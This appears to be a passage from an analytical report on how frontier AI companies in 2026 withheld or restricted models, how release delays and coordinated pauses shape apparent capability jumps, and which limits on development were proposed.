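Companies now keep whole models to themselves, or let only a few outsiders use them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first, and limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. That month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. The mathematical proofs that OpenAI published in October also came from an unreleased model.

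By late November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, according to an Axios article reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group.

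Cancelling a release can make steady progress look like a jump. If a company's models improve by two points every six weeks and it cancels the release of one, the public waits twelve weeks and sees a four-point jump. OpenAI's customers went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in eleven weeks without using the version in between.

If a company kept every model secret for three months, the public would see the same curve three months late, with no added jump. But suppose a company gains 14 points a year and gradually extends its delay from one month to seven over a year. The public sees only seven points of progress that year. If the company then returns to a one-month delay, the other seven points arrive at once.

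The timing of releases can greatly affect how fast a developer seems to progress, as Google's record in 2026 shows. Its large models gained 11 points in eight months, from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 155 in February to Gemini 4 Argon's 166 in October, which is only slightly faster than the usual rate. Mantell and Stewart describe Argon's score as a big jump from the 157 of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in early September. That comparison gives about eight months of progress in six weeks, but Flash is a line of smaller models.

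Jumps of this kind are small by historical standards. A company can release at once only the progress it has made in secret. To produce a ten-year discontinuity after a year of secrecy, it would have to progress about eleven times as fast as usual during that year. Competition also limits how long a company can keep the public from having a model as good as its own, since the public can use a rival's model if the rival is seven weeks behind and willing to sell. This limit disappears if all the leading companies hold back their models together.

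Some restrictions apply to a single ability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Only organisations verified by Anthropic can use Mythos 5.2. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. If someone found a way round Fable 5.2's safeguards, the public could suddenly gain a dangerous ability without any new training.

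Open-weight developers eventually reproduce much of what the leading companies restrict. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview scored 165 in April. By October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had reached 160, so Anthropic's restrictions probably delayed open access to similar capabilities by at least six months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, which put the best open models four to seven months behind in August.

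Six months may not be long enough to fix the world's software. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Working from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where the flaw is, but an attacker can try it without anyone's approval.

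A company can improve its systems gradually whether or not it sells them, so unreleased models don't refute Christiano's argument. But he expected revenue from each system to fund the next, and an unreleased model can help only by speeding up research or other internal work. Outsiders also lose the warning that gradual progress is supposed to provide. METR's November measurements, by Kinniment and colleagues, covered only public models, so progress inside a company could accelerate for months before it affected the measurements.

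### Slowing down together

The leading companies have begun to ask for limits on their own competition. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that gathered 1,171 signatures. It warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. By the end of November, this had led to a voluntary agreement but no new laws.

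Anthropic then slowed down on its own, postponing the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that it wanted the model to meet a higher safety standard. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.

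Six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, so the pause sets Anthropic back by at most a third of the five-point lead that Fable 5.2 had over the first Astra. The setback is probably smaller, because Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research and can use the results when training starts. Its next model may therefore come later and be a bigger improvement than it would have been in November.

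A longer pause would lead to a bigger jump in progress when it ended. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* raises this worry as part of a case for OpenAI's strategy, though its two authors aren't fully convinced by the case. If governments banned large training runs, factories would still make chips, so developers could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended.

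Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the compute available for a training run grew at the same rate during a one-year ban, the first run afterwards could use 2.5 times as much. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, so the larger run would gain about six points, or five months of progress, which is less than half of the year lost to the ban. The gain would be larger if researchers kept improving algorithms during the ban, and smaller if chip companies cut production because their customers couldn't use the chips.

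A pause also changes the gap between rivals, in a direction that depends on what the leader stops doing. If the leader stops training while others continue, they catch up. If it keeps training but delays its releases, ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or widen, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. Limits on American computing power would reduce the United States' lead, but by less than people might expect. By the figures above, a company that gave up half its training compute would lose about 4.5 points, or four months of progress. It would lose more over time if it also had less compute for experiments.

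Rules could also widen the gaps between domestic developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to consider compulsory risk assessments and independent audits. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because small companies can't afford the costs that large ones can. Both men have reasons to take the side they do. If Sacks is right about the costs, the rules would leave fewer developers, whereas Christiano's first premise is that there are many.

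Amodei also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit on recursive self-improvement among Amodei's principles, and a compulsory wait would act as one. In Burtsev's example of a six-month cycle, a wait that added three months would lengthen the shortest possible doubling time for AI's effect on research from ten months to fifteen. A three-month lead over a rival would still last three months, but each month of it would represent less progress. If customers could use the model during the wait, they would have it before it started to speed up the company's research, so the public might get more warning than it does now.

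Any limit needs a measure, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. It is easy to compute, but it measures only the first stage of training. Companies under such a limit could put more effort into training on problems with checkable answers, and their models might get much better at research while their perplexity barely changed.

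OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November. Companies would agree on thresholds for how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next one. While the leader waited at a threshold, its rivals could catch up. But if they all continued their research while they waited, several could cross within weeks of each other, each with months of unreleased improvements. The size of the next jump in capability that the public sees would then depend on how far apart the companies had set the thresholds.
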